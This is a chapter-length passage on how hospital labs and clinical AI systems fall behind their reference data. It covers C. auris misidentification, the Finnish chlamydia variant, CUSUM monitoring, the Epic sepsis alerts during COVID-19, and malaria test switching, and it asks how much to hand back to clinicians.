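A published list helps only if laboratories act on it. In April 2018 Belgium's public health institute sent an unlabelled *C. auris* isolate to the clinical laboratories of Belgium and Luxembourg. It asked them to treat the isolate as if it came from the blood of a patient transferred from Kuwait, and to state whether they would send it to a reference laboratory. Dewaele, Lagrou and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital Laboratory Survey for Identification of Candida auris in Belgium*, report the 142 replies:

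| Result reported | Laboratories | Would not refer the isolate |
|---|---|---|
| *C. auris* | 82 | 34 |
| *C. haemulonii* | 27 | 13 |
| No species | 29 | 5 |
| Another species | 4 | 2 |

Most of the laboratories that failed to identify a species would have asked for help. Almost half of those that got the incorrect result *C. haemulonii* would not have, even though they knew that the patient came from abroad. A wrong identification discourages people from looking further, so the trigger has to list *C. haemulonii* by name.

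Outdated reference data explain most of the errors. Of the 27 laboratories that reported *C. haemulonii*, 23 used VITEK 2 with software 7.01, and the other four used VITEK MS with a library that lacked *C. auris*. The nine VITEK 2 users who reported *C. auris* had version 8.01, released shortly before the survey. Of the 72 Biotyper users, 71 were right, although many struggled to reach the usual score of 2.0. Their libraries held only three *C. auris* strains, all from East Asia, and the test strain probably belonged to a Middle Eastern branch.

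A Dutch survey two months earlier had a similar result. Buil and colleagues sent three *C. auris* isolates, among others, to laboratories across the Netherlands, and 47 replied. Of the 33 Biotyper users, 32 identified all three isolates correctly. Only three of the 12 VITEK MS users did so, and those three had added a DNA test. Of 14 laboratories whose main method could misidentify the yeast, only two said they would test suspicious results further.

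Some of the other laboratories had referral rules that could miss *C. auris*. Two planned to send out any yeast that they could not identify, but both used VITEK 2, which identified the test isolates as *C. haemulonii*, so the rule would not have applied. Two more would have referred unidentified yeasts only from blood and other normally sterile sites. Their rule would miss patients who carry *C. auris* on their skin without being ill but can still spread it.

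Both surveys are eight years old, and manufacturers have since updated the libraries. But the 2026 review *Candida auris in the Middle East and North Africa* still calls misidentification a defining problem in diagnosing *C. auris* and urges caution with VITEK 2 results.

### The Finnish chlamydia variant

A false negative usually gives a case-level trigger nothing to work on, but the Finnish chlamydia variant left a faint signal.

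The test, Hologic's Aptima Combo 2, copies a stretch of the bacterium's ribosomal RNA. A probe that gives off light binds to the copies, and the instrument measures the light in relative units. When only chlamydia gives a signal, the manufacturer's cut-offs are:

- below 25 units, negative
- from 25 to 99, equivocal
- 100 or more, positive

The software also considers how the light develops over time, so it can report a sample slightly above 25 as negative.

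In February 2019 Turku University Hospital tested two samples a patient had given on the same day. A broader test for sexually transmitted infections clearly found chlamydia in the urine, but Aptima Combo 2 found none in the swab. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* (Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues, 2019) credits an alert trainee microbiologist with noticing the conflict. The patient had also tested negative twice in January, and had a partner who had tested positive at a laboratory in another part of the country that used a different test. Aptima Combo 2's negative results normally went straight into the laboratory's computer system, but staff handled the broader test more by hand, so a person saw its result.

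The laboratory ran the urine twice on Aptima Combo 2 and got signals of 25 and 26, which the instrument reported as negative. It then agreed to use the broader test whenever a patient tested negative despite clinical suspicion. Two more cases appeared within a week, with signals of 23 and 28. On Aptima CT, a Hologic test that detects a different piece of RNA, all three patients' samples gave more than 6,000 units.

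The cause was a single changed letter in the RNA where the probe binds. Hokynar, Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues (2019), in *The Finnish New Variant of Chlamydia trachomatis with a Single Nucleotide Polymorphism*, found this change in 39 of 40 samples on which the two Hologic tests disagreed. It suppressed most, but not all, of the light. Since the vast majority of samples gave less than 10 units, a reading in the twenties was unusual.

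### Choosing the retest threshold

Three Finnish laboratories retested negative and equivocal samples with Aptima CT. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues give the number that turned out positive in each range of the original signal:

| Original signal | Turku | Helsinki | United Medix | Positive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 1 of 916 | 2 of 330 | 0 of 51 | 0.2% |
| 11–15 | 1 of 9 | 7 of 266 | 2 of 101 | 2.7% |
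| 16–19 (United Medix 16–20) | none tested | 13 of 71 | 3 of 10 | 20% |
| 20–84 (United Medix 21–84) | 13 of 15 | 68 of 73 | 31 of 31 | 94% |

A "negative" result above 20 units was nearly always wrong. Turku at first retested everything from 10 units up, but counted a patient as a case only if the signal was between 20 and 84.

In June, experts from several countries, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) and Hologic agreed on a common range. Where laboratories suspect false negatives, Unemo, Getman and colleagues (2019), in *Letter to the editor*, advise retesting any sample between 15 and 99 units, whatever result the instrument reports. Hologic's safety notice that month also set the lower limit at 15.

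Starting at 25, the existing line between negative and equivocal, would have been much simpler but would have missed 17 of the 39 samples in which Hokynar and colleagues confirmed the mutation. Starting at 11 would have caught a few more infections but required many more retests, since retesting 266 samples with signals between 11 and 15 in Helsinki found seven infections.

The letter specifies a confirming test with a different genetic target, because repeating the same test on this variant fails again for the same reason, as Turku's duplicate run had shown. This departs from Hologic's standing advice, which was to repeat the same test after an equivocal result and ask for a new sample if the second result was also equivocal.

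By 24 May, Finnish laboratories had retested 2,314 samples and found 196 positives, according to ECDC's *Chlamydia trachomatis false-negative test results by Aptima Combo 2 CT/NG assay* (2019). Aptima Combo 2 had probably missed 6% to 10% of chlamydia infections where laboratories used it. The 6% figure comes from Turku's stored signals for the second half of 2018, and the 10% figure from three weeks of retesting there in March 2019. The share was smaller in Örebro, Sweden, where *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* (Unemo, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) traced two missed cases out of 158 to the variant.

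The same rule had very different yields in other countries. In Norway, Johansen, Kløvstad and colleagues confirmed the variant in 81 of 97 samples that met the definition of a possible case (*The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection*, 2019). They also found a different mutation in a sample with a signal of exactly 15, which suggests that other variants could fall below the threshold.

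England's laboratories retested 11,518 of 242,505 samples in 11 weeks. Roberts, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence of new variants of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection*, found no cases of the Finnish variant and two patients with other new variants, about one for every 5,800 retests. The retests were useful because at least 266 were positive, but most of these samples probably contained small amounts of ordinary chlamydia, which Aptima CT detects better. The low number of variant cases also reassured England's health officials that they did not need to recall patients.

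### Warnings in the stored signals

Hokynar and colleagues reviewed almost 434,000 negative results from Helsinki. The share with signals between 10 and 19 rose from 10% in late 2014 to 40% in 2018. Most of this rise must have a cause other than the variant, because only 20 of the 337 Helsinki samples with signals between 11 and 19 were positive on retesting. Hokynar and colleagues suggest reagent batches or a gradual shift in the instruments as possible explanations.

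Signals between 20 and 84 are better evidence. In Helsinki, their share began to rise in early 2017 and reached 1.2% of all samples by the end of that year. The instruments' maintenance records showed no fault that would explain the rise. A sample taken in 2015 from one patient with the confirmed variant had a signal of 23. So the laboratory probably had usable evidence about two years before the trainee in Turku noticed the conflict, but its staff saw only the result "negative", without the signal value.

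Weak signals can also come from instruments that need servicing. Turku had a similar rise in 2016 and 2017 that mostly disappeared after engineers serviced the instruments. A laboratory that sees more samples reach its retest threshold should check the service log as well as the bacteria.

### The parts of a usable rule

The two rules have the same basic structure, and both leave gaps that a hospital has to fill:

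| Part | *C. auris* on VITEK 2 | Chlamydia on Aptima Combo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Software 8.01 and all older versions | The test as sold before Hologic added a second chlamydia probe |
| Suspect result | *C. haemulonii*, *C. duobushaemulonii* or no *Candida* species | Signal from 15 to 99, whether "negative" or "equivocal" |
| Confirming test | Mass spectrometry with a suitable library, or sequencing | A test with a different genetic target |
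| Interim precautions | Transmission-based precautions, and notice to health departments | None specified |
| Person responsible | None named | None named |
| Expiry | None, though CDC warns that the list may change | When the laboratory adopts the revised test |

For chlamydia, the obvious interim precaution is to hold the negative report until the second test is done, because someone who has received a negative result may stop worrying and infect a partner.

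The failure to name who is responsible is more serious. CDC and Hologic can address only laboratories in general, and the Belgian survey shows how many laboratories let a suspect result pass. A hospital should assign the job to a specific post and have its software hold the report until the person in that post has dealt with the suspect result.

A rule also needs an expiry date, or laboratories will keep paying for retests after the gap has closed. Roberts and colleagues set theirs to expire on the arrival of the revised chlamydia test, which was ready for evaluation by 2020. *Surveillance for Chlamydia trachomatis variants escaping detection with the Aptima Combo 2* (Roy, Beirnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that the revised test detected all 15 variant samples the study had found in Canada. It is safer for the expiry date to trigger a review than to end the rule automatically, because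 a hospital whose *C. haemulonii* rule lapsed on the day it installed VITEK 2 version 8.01 would have gone back to missing some branches of *C. auris*.

Written out in full, a hospital's rule for VITEK 2 might be:

> When VITEK 2 (software version 8.01 or earlier) identifies a yeast from any body site as *C. haemulonii* or *C. duobushaemulonii*, or gives no species, the laboratory system withholds the name and reports "yeast, identification to follow". The duty microbiologist sends the isolate for sequencing the same day, asks the infection control nurse to start precautions, and notifies the health department. The head of microbiology reviews this rule at every software update, and by 1 June 2027 at the latest.

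Rules that match text also fail when names change. Taxonomists have moved *Candida auris* to a new genus, and the UK guidance now uses the name *Candidozyma auris*. Software that searches only for the old name will miss results reported under the new one.

### Other triggers and what they miss

Several broader triggers can be written with less prior knowledge of the gap. One of them, disagreement between test methods, exposed the chlamydia variant. Its main limit is cost. Roy and colleagues considered running both Hologic tests on every sample but found it impossible at the volumes Canadian laboratories handle. Hokynar and colleagues instead suggest regularly testing a random selection of negative samples with a second method.

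The second method also has to cover the right organism. Turku had used another broad test since 2014 as a backup for patients with symptoms, but that version did not include chlamydia. Hokynar and colleagues think the test might have revealed the variant eight months earlier if it had. A disagreement between tests also doesn't show which one is wrong, or why. One of their 40 discordant samples contained chlamydia without the mutation.

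Acting on a result that contradicts the patient's symptoms takes almost no resources, and in Turku it found two more cases in a week. But most chlamydia infections cause no symptoms, especially in women, so this trigger can find only a minority of the missed cases. It also depends on communication between the clinic and the laboratory. An infected partner is also useful evidence that a result may be wrong, even when the patient feels well.

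Rules for an organism that arrives from elsewhere can use travel and exposure as triggers. The UK guidance suggests flagging high-risk samples from patients who have spent a night in a foreign healthcare facility in the past year, or who come from a British unit with a *C. auris* outbreak. Foreign travel alone stops working as a trigger once the organism is established locally. Of the 51 New York patients whose doctors had sent samples because of illness, 31 had come to hospital from a long-term care facility and only four had travelled abroad in the previous five years, so a travel question would have missed more than nine in ten.

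Treatment failure usually appears too late to be a good trigger for returning a result, and some errors never lead to it. For example, a patient with a false negative chlamydia result gets no treatment that could fail. A rule based on treatment failure would also miss the 61 people in New York who were identified only through screening for *C. auris*. Such a rule is more useful for resistance, which can appear during treatment, and the UK guidance asks laboratories to repeat susceptibility tests when they suspect that treatment is failing.

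An implausible resistance pattern is an unreliable trigger for *C. auris* because resistance varies by place. In New York, 50 of the 51 patients' first isolates resisted fluconazole, a standard antifungal drug, but in Colombia only 28 of 93 isolates did. A rule based on fluconazole resistance would have missed 70% of the Colombian isolates. The trigger also requires a susceptibility test, which many laboratories run only on yeasts from serious infections, and a breakpoint to interpret the result. *C. auris* has no established breakpoints, and the UK's reference laboratory uses those for *C. albicans*.

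## Deciding when to withdraw the system from a whole class of cases

A rule that sends every *C. haemulonii* result to a microbiologist works because someone has already found out which wrong name the instrument gives. When a gap in the reference data is new, nobody knows which wrong result to look for. Other gaps affect too many results for such a rule, because the suspect result is "negative" or "susceptible" and makes up most of what the laboratory reports. In both situations, a hospital needs a *system-level trigger* that returns a whole class of cases to people. The trigger may be a condition across many cases or an outside warning, and the class may be one drug, one type of sample or everything the system reports.

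These triggers usually show that something has changed, but not what. Acting on them is also expensive, so the hospital has to decide how much evidence to require and how many cases to return to clinicians.

### What to watch

| What to watch | Gap it can reveal | Common harmless cause of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or image brightness | Patients or equipment unlike those in the training set | A new season or a hospital merger |
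| Mix of results | An unlisted organism reported as its relative, or a test target that has mutated | A real outbreak, or a change in who gets tested |
| Rate of "no match" | An organism unlike anything in the library | Operator mistakes |
| Agreement with random expert checks | Any error the expert can recognise | Mistakes by the expert |
| Age of the reference data | Any gap that grows with time | Nothing relevant has changed |
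| Warnings from regulators, health agencies or manufacturers | Gaps that others have found | The new variant has not reached the area |

A hospital can track the first three every day because they need no confirmed diagnoses. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, suggest comparing a model's recent answers with its earlier ones, including how confident it was and how often it gave each diagnosis.

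An organism that resembles nothing in the library raises the "no match" rate, but one that resembles a listed species changes the mix of results by raising that species' count. For example, a simple count of *C. haemulonii* results might have exposed *C. auris* in Colombia earlier. The "no match" rate should be compared with a local baseline, which was 4.5% for the approved library in Shenyang. Staff should also check the instrument before attributing a change to the library.

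An age limit on reference data is crude, but it works even when a gap in the data produces no signal. The limit should depend on how fast the subject changes. A CLSI breakpoint table is due for a check after about a year, and a PCR test for a fast-mutating virus needs a much shorter limit.

Outside warnings cost a hospital almost nothing, but they help only if somebody there reads them. In *False-negative RDT results and implications of new reports* (2017), WHO warned malaria programmes, purchasing agencies, regulators and manufacturers about parasites that a common rapid test cannot detect. Warnings can also come from staff. In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that doctors can notice failures that automated monitoring misses. Their article is a commentary and offers no data on this point, but nurses noticed such a failure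 in the sepsis case described below.

### A running score for expert checks

Of these signals, only random expert checks measure accuracy directly. The expert must use better reference data than the system, or both will make the same mistake.

Suppose a microbiologist re-examines ten randomly chosen results a week by sequencing. The microbiologist normally disagrees with the system 2% of the time, and the laboratory wants to know whether the rate has risen to 6%. One week's results can't reliably show this, because at least one disagreement will occur in 18% of weeks at the normal rate and in 46% at the higher rate.

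In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend borrowing methods from factory quality control, including the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which keeps a running score of the evidence from successive checks. Each check changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of its outcome at a rate of 6% divided by the probability at 2%.

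- A disagreement adds ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.099.
- An agreement adds ln(0.94/0.98) = −0.042.
- The score cannot fall below zero, so a long good spell does not build up credit that would hide a later problem.
- The alarm goes off when the score reaches 3.

Suppose the score starts at zero and the microbiologist disagrees with the system on checks 5, 14, 27 and 41. After these four checks the score is 1.10, 1.86, 2.46 and just over 3, respectively, and the last value raises the alarm. The disagreements span 37 checks, counting both the first and the last. One more agreement in that span would have left the score just short of 3. Three disagreements are enough to raise the alarm if they fall within ten checks.

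At a true rate of 6%, the alarm takes 92 checks on average, or about nine weeks. (Dividing 3 by the average gain per check gives 112, which is too high because it ignores the floor at zero.) At the normal 2%, false alarms come about every 1,330 checks. The laboratory can trade one figure against the other by moving the alarm level:

| Alarm level | Average checks to detect 6% | Time at ten a week | Average checks between false alarms | Time at ten a week |
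|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 5 to 6 weeks | 370 | 8 to 9 months |
| 3 | 92 | 9 weeks | 1,330 | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 130 | 13 weeks | 4,000 | Nearly 8 years |

More weekly checks make detection faster and false alarms rarer. With twenty checks a week and the alarm at 4, detection takes six or seven weeks and false alarms come nearly four years apart. Both figures are better than with ten checks a week and the alarm at 3, but the checks take twice as much staff time.

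In the nine weeks before the alarm, a system that reports 1,000 results a week will release about 370 additional wrong answers if every extra disagreement is a real error. Smaller gaps take longer to find. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 cases belonged to a species missing from the library, which would raise the disagreement rate only from 2% to about 4%. Detecting that increase takes about 205 checks, or 20 weeks. The laboratory could find such a gap sooner by checking equal numbers of results for each reported name instead of a random sample of all results, because at least 40% of the results with the relative's name were wrong.

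Some diagnoses are confirmed too late to guide a decision about withdrawing the system. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome instead, such as survival to five days for a model that predicts survival to 30 days. They also point out that if an alert leads a doctor to treat a patient and the treatment prevents the illness, the alert looks like a false alarm, so a more effective system will seem to lose accuracy faster. Withholding the system's answers for a random group of patients would solve this statistically, but it raises ethical questions.

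### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The best-known withdrawal of a clinical model happened without any measurement of accuracy. The model calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easy to miss early. It updates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

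Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts before and after each hospital's first case of COVID-19, allowing at most one alert per patient per day. These are some of the weekly averages across all 24 hospitals:

| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
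| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. In the first week after the case, the number of alerts had dipped, although the share of patients with an alert had begun to rise.

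The share of patients with alerts can also mislead, because it rises when healthier patients leave. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the 953 patients with alerts had all stayed and only healthier patients had left, the share would have reached 14% with no extra alerts. A hospital that monitors the mix of results should therefore follow both the count and the share.

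The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the university's committee for clinical AI, call the alerts spurious. They write that the pandemic had changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model relied on.

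The number of alerts doesn't establish this, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. They did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and many of the additional alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died. Pausing the alerts was probably reasonable whether or not they were correct, because staff could not respond to so many and many hospitals' sepsis routines assume a bacterial infection. But neither publication reports what happened to patients with sepsis while the alerts were off, so whether the pause harmed them is unknown.

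### Later versions of the Epic model

The first version had problems besides the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

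In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Those figures exclude patients who became septic in their first hour without a blood count, for whom the model gives no reliable score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

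The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluation. A hospital that kept 25 without testing it could miss many more cases or raise far more alerts than it expected.

The model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. So a hospital that changes its definition partway through monitoring will see a jump in measured accuracy even if the model and the patients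 stay the same. Dutta and colleagues tracked accuracy week by week and detected no drift, but their study lasted less than six months and included no shock like that of 2020.

An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Vaidya that a recent critical analysis drew largely on studies of first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but Epic's figures show that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original version in August 2025, while 95 used the second.

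### When to replace a malaria test

Malaria programmes have a published threshold at which they should stop using a test, while hospitals with sepsis models do not. The most common rapid malaria tests detect HRP2, a protein made by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite. Some parasites have lost the gene for this protein, *hrp2*, and often a related gene, *hrp3*. The tests do not detect parasites that lack both genes, and nothing in the negative result would set off a case-level trigger.

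WHO recommends switching to another type of test when more than 5% of patients with symptoms of *P. falciparum* malaria get a false negative because their parasites lack the *hrp2* gene. The share of parasites without *hrp2* can be much higher than the share of patients missed, because the test sometimes reacts to the protein from *hrp3* and because a patient may also carry parasites that still have *hrp2*.

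WHO's *Surveillance template protocol for pfhrp2/pfhrp3 gene deletions* (2024) explains the figure of 5%. The alternative tests detect LDH, an enzyme the parasite needs to survive, but they have been less sensitive to ordinary infections. At around 5%, the HRP2 test begins to miss more patients because of deletions than an LDH test would miss because of its lower sensitivity. This is the same comparison as in Chow's rule, applied to a whole country instead of a single case.

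The protocol measures the rate province by province:

1. The malaria programme chooses about ten health facilities in a province.
2. Staff test every consenting patient with suspected malaria twice, once with the HRP2 test and once with an LDH test or a microscope, and keep dried spots of blood.
3. They continue until each facility has 30 confirmed *P. falciparum* cases, or 300 in all.
4. A reference laboratory looks for the deletions in samples that were negative on the HRP2 test and positive on the other.
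5. A statistical program estimates the probability that the true rate of missed cases is above 5%, allowing for similarities between patients at the same facility.
6. If that probability is at least 95% in any province, the whole country should switch. If no province reaches it, the country should repeat the survey within two years.

A survey of 300 cases would need about 22 missed cases to trigger a switch, even if patients at the same facility were no more alike than patients elsewhere. Fifteen, which is exactly 5%, would not be enough. WHO chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of triggering a switch when the true rate is 10%, so a province where the test misses 6% or 7% of patients will often fall short. Falling short means only that the evidence is insufficient, yet the country may keep the test for another two years. Smaller samples would fall short more often, and larger ones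 are hard to collect. Surveying only six facilities raises the number of confirmed cases needed to 678.

WHO gives two reasons for a nationwide switch. Mathematical models predict that parasites without *hrp2* will spread wherever only HRP2 tests are used, presumably because the patients who carry them go untreated. Using several tests in one country also complicates purchasing and training.

The deletions are widespread, but few countries have crossed the threshold. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (2025) reports them in 40 of 47 surveyed countries, three of which had switched tests. According to WHO's *Response plan to pfhrp2 gene deletions, second edition*, the places that need a new test are in South America and the Horn of Africa. Eritrea found both genes missing in 80% of parasites and had to change its policy urgently, and Djibouti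 and Ethiopia later adopted other tests too. As with the weak chlamydia signals in Finland, evidence of the deletions went unexamined for years. Scientists first reported them in the Peruvian Amazon in 2010, but stored samples showed that 21% of parasites there already had them from 1998 to 2001, and 41% from 2003 to 2005.

The argument for the 5% threshold may be going out of date. Slides from MESA (2025), a malaria research alliance, list newer tests that detect LDH with no loss of sensitivity. WHO (2026) approved three LDH tests for purchase by public health programmes in April 2026 and kept the 5% threshold. If a replacement test misses no more ordinary infections than the HRP2 test, accuracy is no reason to delay switching until 5% of patients are going undiagnosed. Price, supply and retraining might still be reasons to wait. As of late 2025, manufacturers had not scaled up production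 of the alternatives.

### Whether a change in inputs is enough to stop a system

Few other diagnostic systems have a survey of this kind to support them. More often, a hospital notices that its patients or images have changed but does not yet know whether the system's answers have got worse. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of a working group convened by the UK's medical device regulator. It distinguishes changes in the inputs, changes in how common the diagnoses are or how they are labelled, and changes in the link between inputs and diagnoses.

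There is a good case against stopping a system just because its inputs have changed. Inputs change all the time, and if the model still ranks patients correctly, it may not need refitting. The number of patients above a fixed treatment threshold can change, however. If a hospital's patients become older, for example, the model may correctly put more of them at high risk. Stopping it then would take a working tool away from staff while their workload was rising.

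The argument for withdrawing a system promptly is that its errors continue to affect patients while the hospital waits for confirmed diagnoses. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast cancer screening system whose recall rate tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment changed the images, although the women and the model had not changed. A hospital that waited for confirmed cancers before acting would have recalled many healthy women in the meantime.

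The working group judges each change by its speed, size, cause and likely harm. It considers temporary suspension for a sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system, while closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough for a slow, small change in a screening system. It recommends setting one threshold for a warning and a higher one for action, but gives no numbers because the acceptable level of risk depends on how the system is used. Each hospital therefore has to choose its own thresholds, preferably in advance.

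When inputs change, it is usually better to check more of the system's answers than to suspend it. A laboratory that goes from ten expert checks a week to fifty can detect a 6% disagreement rate in about two weeks instead of nine. Immediate suspension makes more sense when the change is sudden, has an obvious way of causing errors, and could lead to serious harm within those two weeks.

However, stable inputs are not evidence that a system is safe. When CLSI lowered the meropenem breakpoint, the correct susceptibility category changed for some bacteria, although their measurements stayed the same. A sibling species missing from the reference data may also barely change the inputs. Monitoring inputs is therefore least effective at detecting the kinds of reference lag that produce the most confident errors.

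### How much to withdraw

Suppose the CUSUM alarm was correct and the system now gets 6% of its results wrong. Under the costs used earlier for Chow's rule, releasing a result then costs 6 units on average and handing it to a clinician costs 10, so withdrawing the system completely would do more harm than good.

The calculation changes if the errors are concentrated in one class. Suppose yeasts make up a tenth of the cases and account for all the additional errors. The error rate for yeasts is then 42%, and the rate for everything else is still 2%.

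| Response | Cases that people decide, per 1,000 | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | 0 | 6,000 |
| Withdraw it from the affected class | 100 | 2,800 |
| Withdraw it from every case | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Partial suspension is by far the least disruptive option here, but it requires knowing which class to withdraw. After an alarm, the first step is to look for what the disagreements have in common, such as a species, a drug, an instrument or a ward. The laboratory system must also be able to hold only that class. A partial suspension can be too narrow. For malaria tests, WHO prefers a nationwide switch, partly because models predict that parasites without *hrp2* will spread wherever HRP2-based tests are the only ones used.

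Full suspension is appropriate when nobody can locate the failure or when it affects most of what the system does, but only if there is a workable alternative. Michigan's doctors and nurses could still diagnose sepsis without the alerts. A laboratory that has lost the staff or equipment for its older methods may be unable to return to them. Even hospitals with plenty of staff come to depend on these systems. In the 2026 test of Epic's second version, researchers could not run both versions silently side by side because the hospitals relied on them for patient care.

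In parallel human reading, the system keeps running, but a person also reads every case and makes the decision. This takes at least as much staff time as full suspension, so few hospitals could keep it up for more than a few weeks. However, it lets the hospital compare the person's answer with the system's on every case, which shows where the errors are and may allow the hospital to narrow the suspension. The person should give an answer before seeing the system's, because people tend to defer to software. Finlayson and colleagues mention a mammography program that made radiologists worse at detecting cancer because they relied on it too much.

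A hospital that chooses full or partial suspension can still get some of this information with little effort by leaving the system running in the background with its answers hidden. The four health systems that adopted Epic's second version kept the first running this way, which let the researchers compare the two on the same patients.

Whichever form it chooses, a hospital needs someone with the authority to impose it quickly, including at night and at weekends. Feng and colleagues argue that hospitals should not leave this to the manufacturer, which has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product. They want hospitals to set up their own monitoring teams, and regulators to have the power to suspend a system's licence when its accuracy drops substantially at several sites.

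## Making sure clinicians can resolve the cases they receive

Triggers and suspensions move cases from a system to a person, which helps only if the person decides them better than the system would. Clinicians sometimes can't, because their knowledge may be out of date, their time is limited, and the system's answer can mislead them. A laboratory without sequencing equipment may also be unable to distinguish species that its instruments confuse.

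### The case for leaving hard cases to an AI

The best argument against handing difficult cases to doctors comes from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system made by Microsoft. In it, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch costs and check the work. Microsoft published a test of the system in *Science* on 22 October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes these results from the paper's abstract:

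| Source of cases | Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency department admissions | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians in the journal comparison could use reference materials. Physicians without them solved 22% of the cases.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the procedure. The doctor or AI starts with a summary of two or three sentences, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals findings only when asked. A third scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same.

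Under Chow's rule, few cases should go to doctors if results are like these. If doctors err on 64% of cases, a review costs 4 units and a wrong report costs 100, a case should go to a doctor only when the AI's chance of error exceeds 68%, whereas MAI-DxO's average chance of error was 17%.

The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone. Specialists or whole teams usually handle such cases, and Microsoft did not test them, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting. But a hospital could get most of the benefit from a strong general-purpose model without Microsoft's design, since GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the journal cases by itself.

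A smaller study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors with PULSE, a language model that searches medical papers, on 82 published cases of hormone disorders. One senior specialist gave the right first diagnosis in 65.9% of cases, compared with 57.3% for PULSE, 34.6% for junior specialists and 23.4% for residents (doctors in training). The senior specialist's lead over PULSE could be due to chance, but the lead over residents is much too large for that. A rule that returns hard cases to "a doctor" without specifying the level of training is therefore too vague to be safe.

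### What published cases can show about missing diseases

Every case in the journal series ends with a named diagnosis, so the series excludes patients whose disease nobody could identify. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the emergency cases also had to have a final diagnosis, as well as an identifiable complaint. MAI-DxO's scores therefore measure its performance on known diseases, some of them very rare, and provide little evidence of how it would perform on novel cases.

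Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases for a final test, partly because many had appeared after the models' training cut-offs. This is a sensible way to check whether a model has memorised a particular patient's case, but it is not a proper test of reference lag, because a case published in 2025 can involve a disease that doctors described decades ago. A proper test would give COVID-19 cases to a model whose training text stopped in mid-2019. The journal series does include COVID-19 pneumonia, but all the models' training text covered the disease.

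The simulation also supplies test results more freely than a hospital can. When someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the model with the case file generated a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that the test was off track. Physicians checked 508 of the model's responses, including real and invented results, and flagged only eight. That is reassuring for known diseases, but nobody could invent realistic results for a disease that hasn't been described. A real laboratory may also lack the test needed to resolve the case.

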